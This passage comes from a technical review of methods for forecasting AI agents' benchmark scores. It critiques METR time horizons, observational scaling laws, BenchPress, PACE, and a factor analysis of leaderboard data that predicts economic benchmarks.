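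The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons, which widened their intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate is much more certain than the horizons themselves.

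METR's statistical assumptions also affect its time horizon estimates. For example, METR (2026) reports that treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task lowers 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption of METR's curve, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve shared by all 26 AI models in their data. On families of tasks left out of the fit, the flexible curve did better on all 12 of their measures of accuracy.

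The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the gain in accuracy came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizon estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. These models are mainly from the GPT-4 era and determine the lower end of any regression on the index.

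Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI model's ability on a difficulty scale that makes no reference to hours. After a simple rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's log horizon is, in effect, an ability score expressed in hours. This helps to explain why it follows the Epoch index so linearly, since both come from fitting logistic curves to success rates. The regression can therefore relate one ability score to another accurately and still be a poor guide to how many hours of work a model can do.

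Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours. METR has begun to collect evidence on this. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI models did worse where the work called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The regressions described here were fitted to the older tasks, nearly all of which a program could score, so they offer no direct evidence about work of this kind.

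## Predicting agents' scores from simpler tests

The score on most agentic benchmarks is the percentage of tasks a model completes, and several research groups have tried to predict these scores from cheaper tests such as exam questions and short coding problems. The errors they report are often only a few percentage points, but the usefulness of this accuracy depends heavily on which models they tested.

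If a new model is about as strong as others with full results, filling in its missing scores is interpolation, because similar models show roughly what to expect. Predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the data is extrapolation, which assumes that a trend continues beyond the observed range. A buyer comparing existing models mostly needs interpolation, but a government that wants early warning of a dangerous capability needs extrapolation. A low average error in interpolation is only weak evidence that extrapolation will be accurate.

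### Observational scaling laws

The current approach goes back to Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Developers usually fit a scaling law by training several models of different sizes in the same way, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues used public models that already existed, hence "observational". The difficulty is that different developers get different results from the same amount of computation. Their solution was to put a few capabilities between computation and performance, using three equations:

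B_im ≈ γ_i · S_m

S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

σ⁻¹(E_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

In the first equation, B_im is the error rate of model m on simple benchmark i, S_m is a short list of the model's capabilities, and γ_i contains the benchmark's weights on those capabilities. In the second, C_m is the computation used to train the model. The values θ_f and ν_f are specific to the model's family f, such as Llama 2, and describe how efficiently its developer turns computation into capabilities. In the third, E_m is the error rate on the harder task, and σ⁻¹ is the logit, so the error follows an S-shaped curve as capabilities improve. The weights β and the constant α are the same for every family.

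To estimate the capabilities, Ruan and colleagues used 77 base models (models not yet tuned to follow instructions) from 21 families. They ran a principal component analysis on the models' scores on eight standard tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. They interpreted the three as general capability, reasoning and programming, though Kearns's warning about reading abilities into components applies here too. Within each consistently trained family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computation (R² above 0.9).

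For the actual predictions, they fitted a slightly more flexible version of the third equation:

E_m ≈ h σ(β · S_m + α)

Here h lies between 0.8 and 1, which allows for tasks where even a guessing model gets some answers right. In most of their fits it was 1. The formula doesn't include computation, so it works for models like GPT-4 whose developers keep secret how much they used. But it does require the model's own scores on the simple tests, so it can't by itself predict how a model that nobody has built will perform. It can predict how an existing model will do as an agent, using a curve fitted to weaker models.

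Extrapolation along such a curve is sensitive to the slope, as a made-up example shows. Suppose accuracy rises from 5% to 20% as capability increases by one unit. The curve then predicts 54% after one more unit. If the true slope beyond the data is a fifth lower or higher, accuracy will instead be 47% or 62%. The curve may fit the weaker models almost perfectly in all three cases.

Ruan and colleagues designed their tests to require extrapolation. In their standard set-up, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more computation than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the scores of the other 30. The targets included four tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of short tests, on which earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and two kinds of arithmetic. The arithmetic scores would have been too easy to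 predict this way, so they lowered the computation limit to a quarter of the standard one and removed GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems, from the predictors. Predictions from components were much more accurate than predictions from training computation alone.

There is far less evidence for agentic tasks. AgentBench and AgentBoard consist of tasks that take many rounds of action. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on each, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. All three predictions were close, even though the held-out models scored over ten points higher than the models used for fitting. But the curve has five adjustable numbers, and by Zeng and Papailiopoulos's count this part of the study covers only 22 models. Three successes, involving two models, are encouraging but too few to estimate how often such predictions fail. The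 fitted weights emphasise programming, which raises separate questions about dividing credit among factors.

Ruan and colleagues also preregistered their forecasts, publishing the fitted curves in May 2024 and promising to check them four months later. By September they had collected 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the forecasts for the BIG-Bench tasks matched their results well. This is better evidence than an ordinary held-out test, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to suit models that didn't exist yet. The result supports the general method more than its use for agents, since these tasks require only a short answer.

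The method still requires results on the target benchmark for enough models to fit the curve. Ruan and colleagues showed that those models can be chosen in advance by picking the set whose capabilities give the lowest expected prediction error. In their experiments on prompting techniques for mathematics problems, 12 models chosen this way reproduced the main trends found with 47. Running fewer models could remove most of the initial cost for an agentic benchmark.

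### Forecasts for the start of 2026

Forecasting how future models will score also requires predicting how capable they will be. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of doing this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Two predict a benchmark score directly, from either training computation or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of capability, then convert it to a benchmark score. That measure is either the first principal component of several benchmarks or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

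The two-step methods first fit a straight line through the frontier models, which are those that no earlier model (or model trained with less computation) had beaten. They then fit an S-shaped curve from capability to benchmark score, using all the models. Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models, divided by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, in percentage points.

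| Intermediate measure | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting the principal component from release date, and then the score from the principal component, worked best. But Pimpale and colleagues used the Arena rating for the agent forecasts, because nearly every frontier model had one while many lacked the benchmark scores needed for the principal component. The choice probably matters little, since the test included so few frontier models that the 1.3-point difference between the two methods could easily be noise.

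This test differs from the forecasts it was meant to justify in two larger ways. All six benchmarks were exam-like, covering areas such as mathematics, science and following instructions, so the test didn't check the step from general capability to agentic performance. Some of the test periods were also as short as two months, whereas the forecasts extended almost a year ahead.

The forecasts cover three agentic benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Cybench (hacking challenges) and RE-Bench (AI research engineering). For the first two, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in a simple harness with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages. METR supplied RE-Bench scores for eight models. Pimpale and colleagues made one forecast for the simple harness and, where public results allowed, another for the best public harness. The choice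 of harness nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, from about 33% in the simple one to 62% in the best public one.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple harness | Forecast for January 2026, best harness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.73 | None |

On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast for the best harness was fairly close, but the forecast for a simple harness was much too low. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, six points below the best-harness forecast. The same model scored about 74% on the benchmark team's own leaderboard, where every model gets only a command line. That was 20 points above the simple-harness forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between the two kinds of run, but the actual gap was about seven.

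They had warned of the likely reason, which is that most of their data came from models that answered without long reasoning, and the method did not account for models that use more computation while working on a task. Newer models could plan and check their own work, so they depended less on a harness to organise it, and a trend fitted to earlier models did not capture this change.

Progress on Cybench was probably faster than either forecast. In September 2025, months before the forecast date, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of 37 challenges when allowed ten attempts at each. That result is not directly comparable with a forecast based mostly on single attempts. The RE-Bench forecast is harder to check because METR has mainly used those tasks as part of the larger set from which it estimates time horizons.

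Pimpale and colleagues gave ranges for some of their forecasts, but these were wide enough to be hard to contradict. They expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The interval for reaching the expert baseline on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Filling in missing scores

BenchPress, the matrix-completion method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built, is for the easier task. It takes whatever scores a model already has and predicts the rest, without requiring the same tests for every model. Each percentage is first converted to the logit scale and standardised within its benchmark. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is then

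x̂_mb = x̄ + (x̄_m − x̄) + (x̄_b − x̄) + u_m · v_b

where x̄ is the overall average, x̄_m the model's average and x̄_b the benchmark's average. The last term corrects for a model being better at some kinds of test than others, using two numbers for the model (u_m) and two for the benchmark (v_b). It is this last term that makes BenchPress a rank-2 method.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe a model's scores as largely determined by two numbers. Their evidence is that a simpler completion method, which doesn't use the averages, predicted hidden scores best at rank 2, and that two components explained over 90% of the variance in parts of the table with no missing scores. BenchPress itself uses three numbers per model because it adds the model's average.

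To test the method, they hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the data. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. They tried 84 combinations of score transformation and prediction method, and several others did about as well, so the result doesn't depend much on this formula. With an updated table in August 2026, the median error was 4.4 points.

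The median error does not show how large the worst errors are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated ranges meant to contain the true score 90% of the time, and these were about 27 points wide. That is precise enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but often not to choose between two leading models. BenchPress put pairs of models in the right order 84% of the time, or 92% when their true scores differed by at least five points. It correctly identified 72% of the models in the top tenth of a typical benchmark.

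BenchPress also identifies the five tests most worth running: GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro (science and general knowledge), Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (competitive programming) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). With scores on these, the median error across a model's whole set of scores fell to 3.9 points. A cheaper set of five gave a median error of 4.5 points. Neither set includes a long agentic task, although 26 of the 133 benchmarks in the table involve agents or tools.

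These two figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five tests using the same table on which they measured the error. They also counted the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. A model in the table has 31 scores on average, so up to a sixth of the predictions are correct by definition.

The same counting rule has a much larger effect in their test on 27 new models. The test used only data about earlier models and a few of each new model's own scores, revealed at random. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one revealed score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores in the table, so after ten are revealed, its median error is roughly the smallest of the 11 errors on the unrevealed scores. This is why its error is only 0.5 points. For the three models with the most scores, where the rule matters least, the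 errors with ten revealed were 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points. Ten scores are therefore probably better than five, but the improvement is much smaller than the drop from 4.8 to 2.6 points.

Predictions got worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed models with very similar results, benchmarks that correlated strongly with the target, or most of the target model's scores. Removing all the other benchmarks in the target's category made no detectable difference. This is encouraging for predicting agentic scores from other kinds of tests, although they pooled all categories in this check and didn't examine agentic tests separately.

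Strong correlations in this table can also be accidental. GDPval and WideSearch, a test of web research, correlate at 0.99, but only five models have scores on both. All five are frontier models, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that almost any two benchmarks will correlate in such a small group of similar models. Publication is also selective, and researchers can check predictions only against published scores. The same limitation applies to *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), which uses the BenchPress table as a test case.

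Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the same hidden scores from five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points when they withheld the names of the models and benchmarks, about the same as BenchPress's, and 3.5 points when they included the names. Knowing what a benchmark tests may therefore improve predictions, though GPT-5.5 may instead have memorized some of the published scores.

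### Predicting agent benchmarks from 100 short questions

BenchPress works with whole benchmark scores, but Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, looked for individual questions that predict how well a model will do as an agent. They tried to predict scores on GAIA (research questions that require web browsing and other tools), SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with images, and SWT-Bench, in which the agent writes tests that expose software bugs. The candidate questions came from 19 non-agentic benchmarks covering subjects such as planning, coding, instruction following and visual puzzles. All the agentic scores came from the same harness, so differences between harnesses could not distort the comparison.

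The method, PACE, selects 100 questions for each target in two ways. It chooses some because models' results on them correlate most strongly with their scores on the target. It chooses the rest because they both correlate with the target and contribute a lot to the main patterns of variation across all the questions. PACE then uses a linear regression on each group to predict the agentic score, and averages the two predictions with weights chosen by validation.

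Song and colleagues held out each of their 14 models in turn, used the other 13 to choose the questions and fit the regressions, and then predicted the held-out model's score.

| Target | Mean absolute error (points) | Correlation of predicted and actual scores | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.78 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.61 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.80 | 85% |
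| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.78 | 90% |

The predictions have the smallest error on SWE-bench Verified, where their correlation with the actual scores is also weakest, at 0.61. The 14 models evidently have similar scores on this benchmark, so even a poor prediction can't miss by much. At that correlation, the best linear fit to the predictions would reduce the root-mean-square error by only about a fifth compared with guessing the average. For the version with images, the reduction would be about 40%. The average error of 3.8 points across the four benchmarks therefore makes the short questions look more informative than they are.

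Another reason for caution is that each round uses only 13 models to choose from almost 60,000 questions across the 19 benchmarks. Even if every question were pure noise, the best 100 would have correlations well above 0.7 with the target. Some of the choices also look odd. For SWE-bench Verified, which contains only text, 63 of the 100 questions come from two benchmarks about images, one of visual puzzles and one of web pages. Song and colleagues suggest that these questions separate frontier models especially well, whereas nearly all the models can already do basic coding. That may be right, but with 13 models it's hard to rule out luck.

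The researchers repeated the selection without the held-out model each time, so questions that fit the other models by chance should reduce the measured accuracy rather than inflate it. Lasso regression, which chooses questions and weights in a single step, shows how much this precaution matters. It reproduced GAIA scores to within 0.02 points for the models it was fitted to, but missed by an average of 8.6 points on held-out models. PACE's errors were 4.6 and 5.8 points.

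PACE is cheap once it has been set up. Using 25 questions instead of 100 raised the average error only from 3.8 to 4.0 points. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices, most questions cost about a cent or less, while a full run of SWE-bench Verified costs around $600. Setup is much more expensive, because every calibration model has to complete all four agentic benchmarks and all the candidate questions. Based on the costs Song and colleagues list, this comes to roughly $2,200 per model at Sonnet 4.5's prices, or about $30,000 for 14 similarly priced models. PACE therefore saves money mainly for people who test many versions of a model, such as a developer checking its progress during training.

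Leaving out one model at a time also mostly tests interpolation, because on each benchmark at most one of the 14 held-out models can score higher than all the models used for fitting. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow for models unlike the calibration set and recommend renewing the set regularly.

### When the new model is better than the old ones

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. The methods use a new model's results on a small part of a benchmark, together with earlier models' results, to predict its score on the whole. This looks easier than what PACE does. When the new model resembled earlier ones, the methods worked well, and choosing questions at random and fitting a regression beat most of the more elaborate methods.

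Prediction accuracy fell sharply when the new model was better than the earlier ones. In that case, none of the existing methods consistently beat a plain average of the model's results on a random sample of questions, which uses no information about earlier models.

Suppose, for example, that every earlier model failed the same 30 of a benchmark's 100 questions. Because their results on these questions are all failures, they can't show which of the 30 a stronger model will solve, or whether it will solve any. A regression fitted to those results would predict more failures. If the new model solves 20 of the 30, the prediction will be about 20 points too low. Running the new model on a random sample of the questions avoids this bias, because the sample includes some of the hard ones.

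Some methods fail less badly than others for stronger models. BenchPress uses the new model's own scores on other benchmarks, and some of those scores can show that it is unusually strong. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were all among the strongest models when they came out. When BenchPress was given five of each model's scores, its median errors for these three were 5.9, 4.7 and 5.3 points, close to the median of 4.8 for all 27 new models. Having several scores made a large difference for GPT-5, whose error with only one was 14 points, the second highest of the 27.

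Even so, Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not present BenchPress as a way to forecast stronger models from weaker ones. When they adapted Ruan and colleagues' method to their own table, its median error was 5.9 points, against 4.6 for BenchPress. They attribute this partly to the many gaps in the table, since the older method is designed for models that have all taken the same tests. They say the older method is better for predicting a model stronger than any in the data. However, the only such predictions it has been tested on for agentic tasks are the three for GPT-4 and Claude 2.

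For a model that may be the strongest yet, running part of the agentic benchmark is often safer than predicting its score from simpler tests. A random 100 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks would cost about $120 at the prices Song and colleagues give. If the model can solve three quarters of the tasks, its score on the sample would typically be within about three points of its full score, and this estimate doesn't depend on earlier models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also combined the two approaches by using the sampled questions to correct the average error of a prediction based on earlier models. This was consistently more accurate than the sample average, even for stronger models, but the gains were modest and depended on how similar the new model was to the earlier ones.

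## A test on held-out economic benchmarks

Zhu tested whether several factors predict a model's economic scores better than a plain average of its other scores does. The factors predicted them slightly better, even though the planned rule for counting factors keeps only one.

The data come from a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard that Zhu saved on 6 July 2026, when it listed 548 configurations. Zhu kept the thirteen benchmarks with scores for at least 60 configurations, and the configurations with scores on at least eight of those benchmarks. Zhu then set aside the image test MMMU-Pro, because requiring it would have left at most 66 configurations with complete scores. The final dataset has 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks, but almost all the results come from the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve.

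Four of the benchmarks count as economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench. The other eight are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, AA-Omniscience (factual questions, with a penalty for made-up answers), SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents), IFBench (following precise instructions) and Terminal-Bench Hard.

Moving Terminal-Bench Hard out of the economic group is debatable, because it is an agentic benchmark much like Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Zhu's original plan counted it as economic. Zhu discloses the change but did not run the planned check of moving it back.

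### The hypotheses

Zhu set numerical thresholds before analysing the data. File timestamps show that Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before copying the leaderboard, but deposited it publicly only afterwards. This is weaker evidence than advance registration, and the scores were already public. However, Zhu reports that two of the five criteria failed, one by a tenth of a point. Someone adjusting the thresholds to fit the results would be unlikely to leave those failures in.

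| Question | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one factor dominate? | First factor has over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| Does it follow release date? | Date explains at least 30% of it, and less of any other factor | 50.5% | Yes |
| How much of its dominance is due to date? | Adjusting for date lowers its share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| Do the economic benchmarks have their own factor? | After the adjustment, parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four load at least 0.40, and more than on any other | Only one factor kept | No |
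| Do several factors predict better than one index? | Interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Yes |

### One factor, before and after adjusting for date

Parallel analysis keeps one factor, because the first eigenvalue (9.53) is above its random-data threshold (1.79) and the second (0.91) is below its threshold (1.57). The Kaiser rule and the scree test also keep one factor. Grouping the benchmarks by their correlations, without a factor model, puts ten of the twelve in one block, including three of the four economic ones. τ²-Bench and IFBench branch off separately.

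A single factor has all the common variance by definition, so Zhu calculates how dominant the first factor is from a three-factor solution. There it has 74.5%. To find out how much of this comes from newer models being better at everything, Zhu fits a straight line for each benchmark j:

z_j = a_j + b_j d + r_j

Here z_j is the standardised score, d is the release date, and r_j is the part of the score that the line doesn't predict. Zhu repeats the factor analysis on r_j. Subtracting the lines reduces the covariance between benchmarks j and k by b_j × b_k × the variance of d. If the general factor were only a shared trend, this would remove it.

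Removing a fairly strong time trend can still leave a dominant factor. In Zhu's data, a straight line in release date explains 48% of the variance in the first factor's scores (the 50.5% in the table is for an S-shaped curve). If every pair of the twelve benchmarks correlated at 0.79, and the benchmarks depended on date only through the general factor, subtracting the trend would lower the correlations to about 0.66 and the first principal component's share of total variance from 81% to 69%.

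In the actual data, the adjustment lowered the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, which is too wide to determine whether the share fell at all or whether it fell by 15 points. The 15-point threshold was also poorly justified, because Zhu chose it after misreading Kearns as finding that a correction for model size cut the dominant factor's share from 72% to 41%. Zhu later acknowledged the mistake.

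The first factor's share is unstable in this dataset. When Zhu kept only one configuration per base model, 89 of the 96 rows remained, yet the share rose from 74.5% to 90.2% and the drop after date adjustment rose to 24.1 points. Removing seven rows is unlikely to have changed the relationships between benchmarks that much. More likely, the fitting method does not reliably find a direction for the first factor when benchmarks are so highly correlated, a problem Zhu mentions when discussing small differences between computers.

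For the 58 models with known training computation, adjusting for date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and computation lowered it by only 9.3. This smaller drop probably also reflects the instability of the share, because date and computation together must remove at least as much variance from every benchmark as date does alone. Zhu suggests that the two predictors split the variance they have in common, but that would affect only their separate coefficients.

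The number of factors is more stable, since parallel analysis still keeps only one after the adjustment. The economic benchmarks come together only if the analyst extracts three factors anyway, which none of the planned rules would do. These are the loadings after date adjustment:

| Benchmark | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPval** | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.1** | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
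| **τ³-Banking** | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| **τ²-Bench** | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AA-Omniscience | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| AA-LCR | 0.34 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| SciCode | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| CritPt | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| IFBench | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

The four economic benchmarks, in bold, all load most heavily on factor 1, which Zhu describes as agentic and close to real work. (A loading can exceed 1 when factors are correlated, because it is then a regression weight rather than a correlation.) That description also fits Terminal-Bench Hard, but not AA-Omniscience, which consists of factual questions answered without tools and still loads more heavily on factor 1 than τ³-Banking or τ²-Bench.

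The economic loadings are also imprecise. The interval for τ²-Bench runs from 0.10 to 0.78, and the one for GDPval from 0.44 to 0.99. Factor 3 correlates at 0.67 with factor 1 and 0.72 with factor 2, so even in this solution the abilities overlap a lot. Zhu treats the economic grouping as a hypothesis to test on new data.

### Predicting a benchmark that the factors never included

Zhu removes one economic benchmark at a time and predicts its scores from the other eleven. To prevent leakage, Zhu divides the 96 configurations into five groups and predicts each group's scores using factors and equations fitted only to the other four.

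Zhu compares five sets of predictors, using four statistical methods for each. Ridge regression and elastic net are linear methods. Ridge regression shrinks the weights towards zero to reduce overfitting, and elastic net can also drop predictors altogether. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees. The table shows the result for the method with the lowest error in each case, averaged over the four economic benchmarks.

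| Predictors | Typical error (standard deviations) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.741 | 0.459 |
| Mean of the eleven other scores | 0.474 | 0.771 |
| First factor alone | 0.950 | 0.110 |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 0.808 |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 0.438 | 0.800 |

The mean is a good predictor. Replacing it with three factors reduces the unexplained variance by about a sixth, from 22.9% to 19.2%. Adding facts about the model, such as whether it is a reasoning model, gives no further improvement.

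Zhu measures the improvement as the drop in mean squared error. Because each target has a variance of about 1, the gain of 0.037 equals the difference between the two R² values.

| Target | Gain from using three factors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.044 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.028 | 0.001 to 0.056 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.056 | 0.008 to 0.103 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.038 | −0.011 to 0.086 |
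| All four | 0.037 | 0.019 to 0.055 |

Zhu treats τ²-Bench as the exception because the interval for its gain includes zero, and links this to its weaker relation to the other economic benchmarks. But its estimated gain is larger than those of GDPval and Terminal-Bench. The table shows that the gain is more uncertain, not that it is smaller.

The interval for all four benchmarks together may be too narrow. Its width is about right if a configuration's gains on different benchmarks are unrelated, but if they were perfectly correlated, the interval would run from about 0.002 to 0.072. Zhu also calculates the intervals by resampling errors from predictions already made, which leaves out the variation that a different division into groups would cause. The gain is probably real, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported interval suggests. The 89 distinct base models give almost the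 same gain (0.038), so near-duplicates do not explain it.

Zhu also varied the number of factors. The gain was 0.021 with two factors, 0.037 with three, 0.058 with four and 0.059 with five, so choosing three didn't exaggerate the benefit.

The gain isn't specific to economic benchmarks. When Zhu predicted the eight other benchmarks in the same way, three factors did better than the mean on seven of them, with an average gain of 0.048. This is larger than the gain on economic benchmarks, although Zhu calculated no intervals for it. The leaderboard therefore has some structure that an average misses, but most of that structure lies outside economic work.

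Three factors explain 88% of the variance in held-out GDPval scores, more than they explain for the average economic benchmark. A buyer who relied on these predictions would still get a poor estimate for some models. The non-reasoning setting of Grok 4.3 scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick were among the models furthest below theirs.

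### How one factor can be enough for one test and not the other

A second factor can help with prediction even if it fails parallel analysis, which requires it to account for more variance than chance would produce in a table of that size. To help with prediction, it only has to indicate which of the other benchmarks deserve more weight.

A made-up example shows how much these requirements can differ. Suppose twelve benchmarks form three groups of four, with correlations of 0.85 within groups and 0.75 between them. The first eigenvalue is 9.55, almost the same as in Zhu's data. The second and third are 0.55 each, so parallel analysis would keep one factor.

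The plain mean of eleven benchmarks predicts the twelfth with an R² of 0.76, and the best possible weighting raises this to 0.81. That weighting gives each benchmark in the target's own group more than nine times the weight of each benchmark outside it, because the outside benchmarks add little once the group's own scores are known. The gain of 0.05 is the same whichever benchmark is predicted, and it is close to what Zhu found.

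Zhu attributes the difference between the two results partly to sample size, since 96 configurations are enough for the predictive test but few for the structural one. But even with thousands of configurations, the usual form of parallel analysis would not keep a second factor with an eigenvalue of 0.91, because its threshold approaches 1 as the sample grows.

Statisticians have long known that components with little variance can matter for prediction. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, used four examples to show that they can be as important as those with the most variance. This is because a component's variance describes the predictors and may be unrelated to the target. Dobriban and Owen point out that factor analysis has several purposes, such as interpreting factors or removing noise, and that each may call for a different number of factors.

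Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a similar pattern in the BenchPress data. In the complete parts of their table, one component explained 78% to 90% of the variance, but two gave the best predictions, even when they learned the factors from older models and used them to predict newer models' scores. Unlike Zhu, they found that predictions got worse with more than two components.

### What the gain does and doesn't establish

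The main weakness of the prediction test is that when Zhu predicts GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks are still among the predictors. In the made-up example, removing the other three benchmarks in the target's group lowers the R² to 0.69. The plain mean of the remaining eight is then the best possible predictor, so the entire advantage of using several factors came from the three that were removed.

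Zhu acknowledges that withholding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test, but did not run it. That is the relevant test for anyone hoping to replace economic benchmarks with cheaper ones, because the current procedure needs scores on three economic benchmarks to predict the fourth.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is even more closely related to Terminal-Bench Hard. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the 44 tasks in the Hard set and states that version 2.1 keeps the 89 tasks of version 2.0, with fixes. At least 13 of the 44 also appear, under the same names, in the version 2.0 task lists in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) and *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026). Artificial Analysis runs both sets with the same agent software. Predicting Terminal-Bench 2.1 from Terminal-Bench Hard therefore partly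 means predicting repeated results on the same tasks, which favours any method that can give Terminal-Bench Hard extra weight.

The gain may also come less from the factors than from unequal weights. The mean weights all eleven scores equally, while a regression on three factors produces a weighted sum of the same scores in which the weights can differ. Ridge regression on the eleven scores themselves would help test this explanation, but Zhu doesn't report one. If it predicted as well as the three factors, the factors would be a convenient way to choose weights, and the gain would be no special reason to think they describe underlying abilities.

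There was enough data for such a comparison. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports ridge regressions that predict one image-and-text benchmark from 13 or 14 others. Their errors level off beyond about 64 training models, and Zhu has about 77 configurations in each training set.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos offer some evidence on how the comparison might turn out. They tried a method that picks the benchmarks most correlated with the target, fits a straight line to each, and averages the predictions. Its best median error was 4.64 points, against 4.62 for their best factor-based method. The factors therefore gave little or no improvement in accuracy, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same cases because the simpler method could predict only 84% of the hidden scores. The practical advantage of the factor-based method was that it could handle the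 gaps in the table.

In the methods text, Zhu names the first factor as the baseline for the main comparison, but the reported gain of 0.037 is measured against the mean. Against the first factor, the gain would have been about 0.7. The appendices consistently use the mean, so the methods text probably contains a mistake. The mean is a much stronger baseline, so the discrepancy doesn't inflate the result.

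The first factor explains only 11% of the variance in economic scores, while the mean explains 77%. This is strange because the two should be nearly interchangeable in a table with one dominant factor. Zhu gives no direct explanation, but the cause may be how the study calculates factor scores. For prediction, Zhu uses the weights R⁻¹Λ, which leave out the correlations between the rotated factors. Each factor's score then measures only what remains after subtracting the part that the other factors predict. This removes most of the general ability, because all the factors share it.

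The effect can be large. Suppose two factors correlate at 0.7 and a benchmark depends equally on both. A model's score on the first factor would explain 85% of the variance in the benchmark, but the part of that score unrelated to the second factor would explain only 15%.

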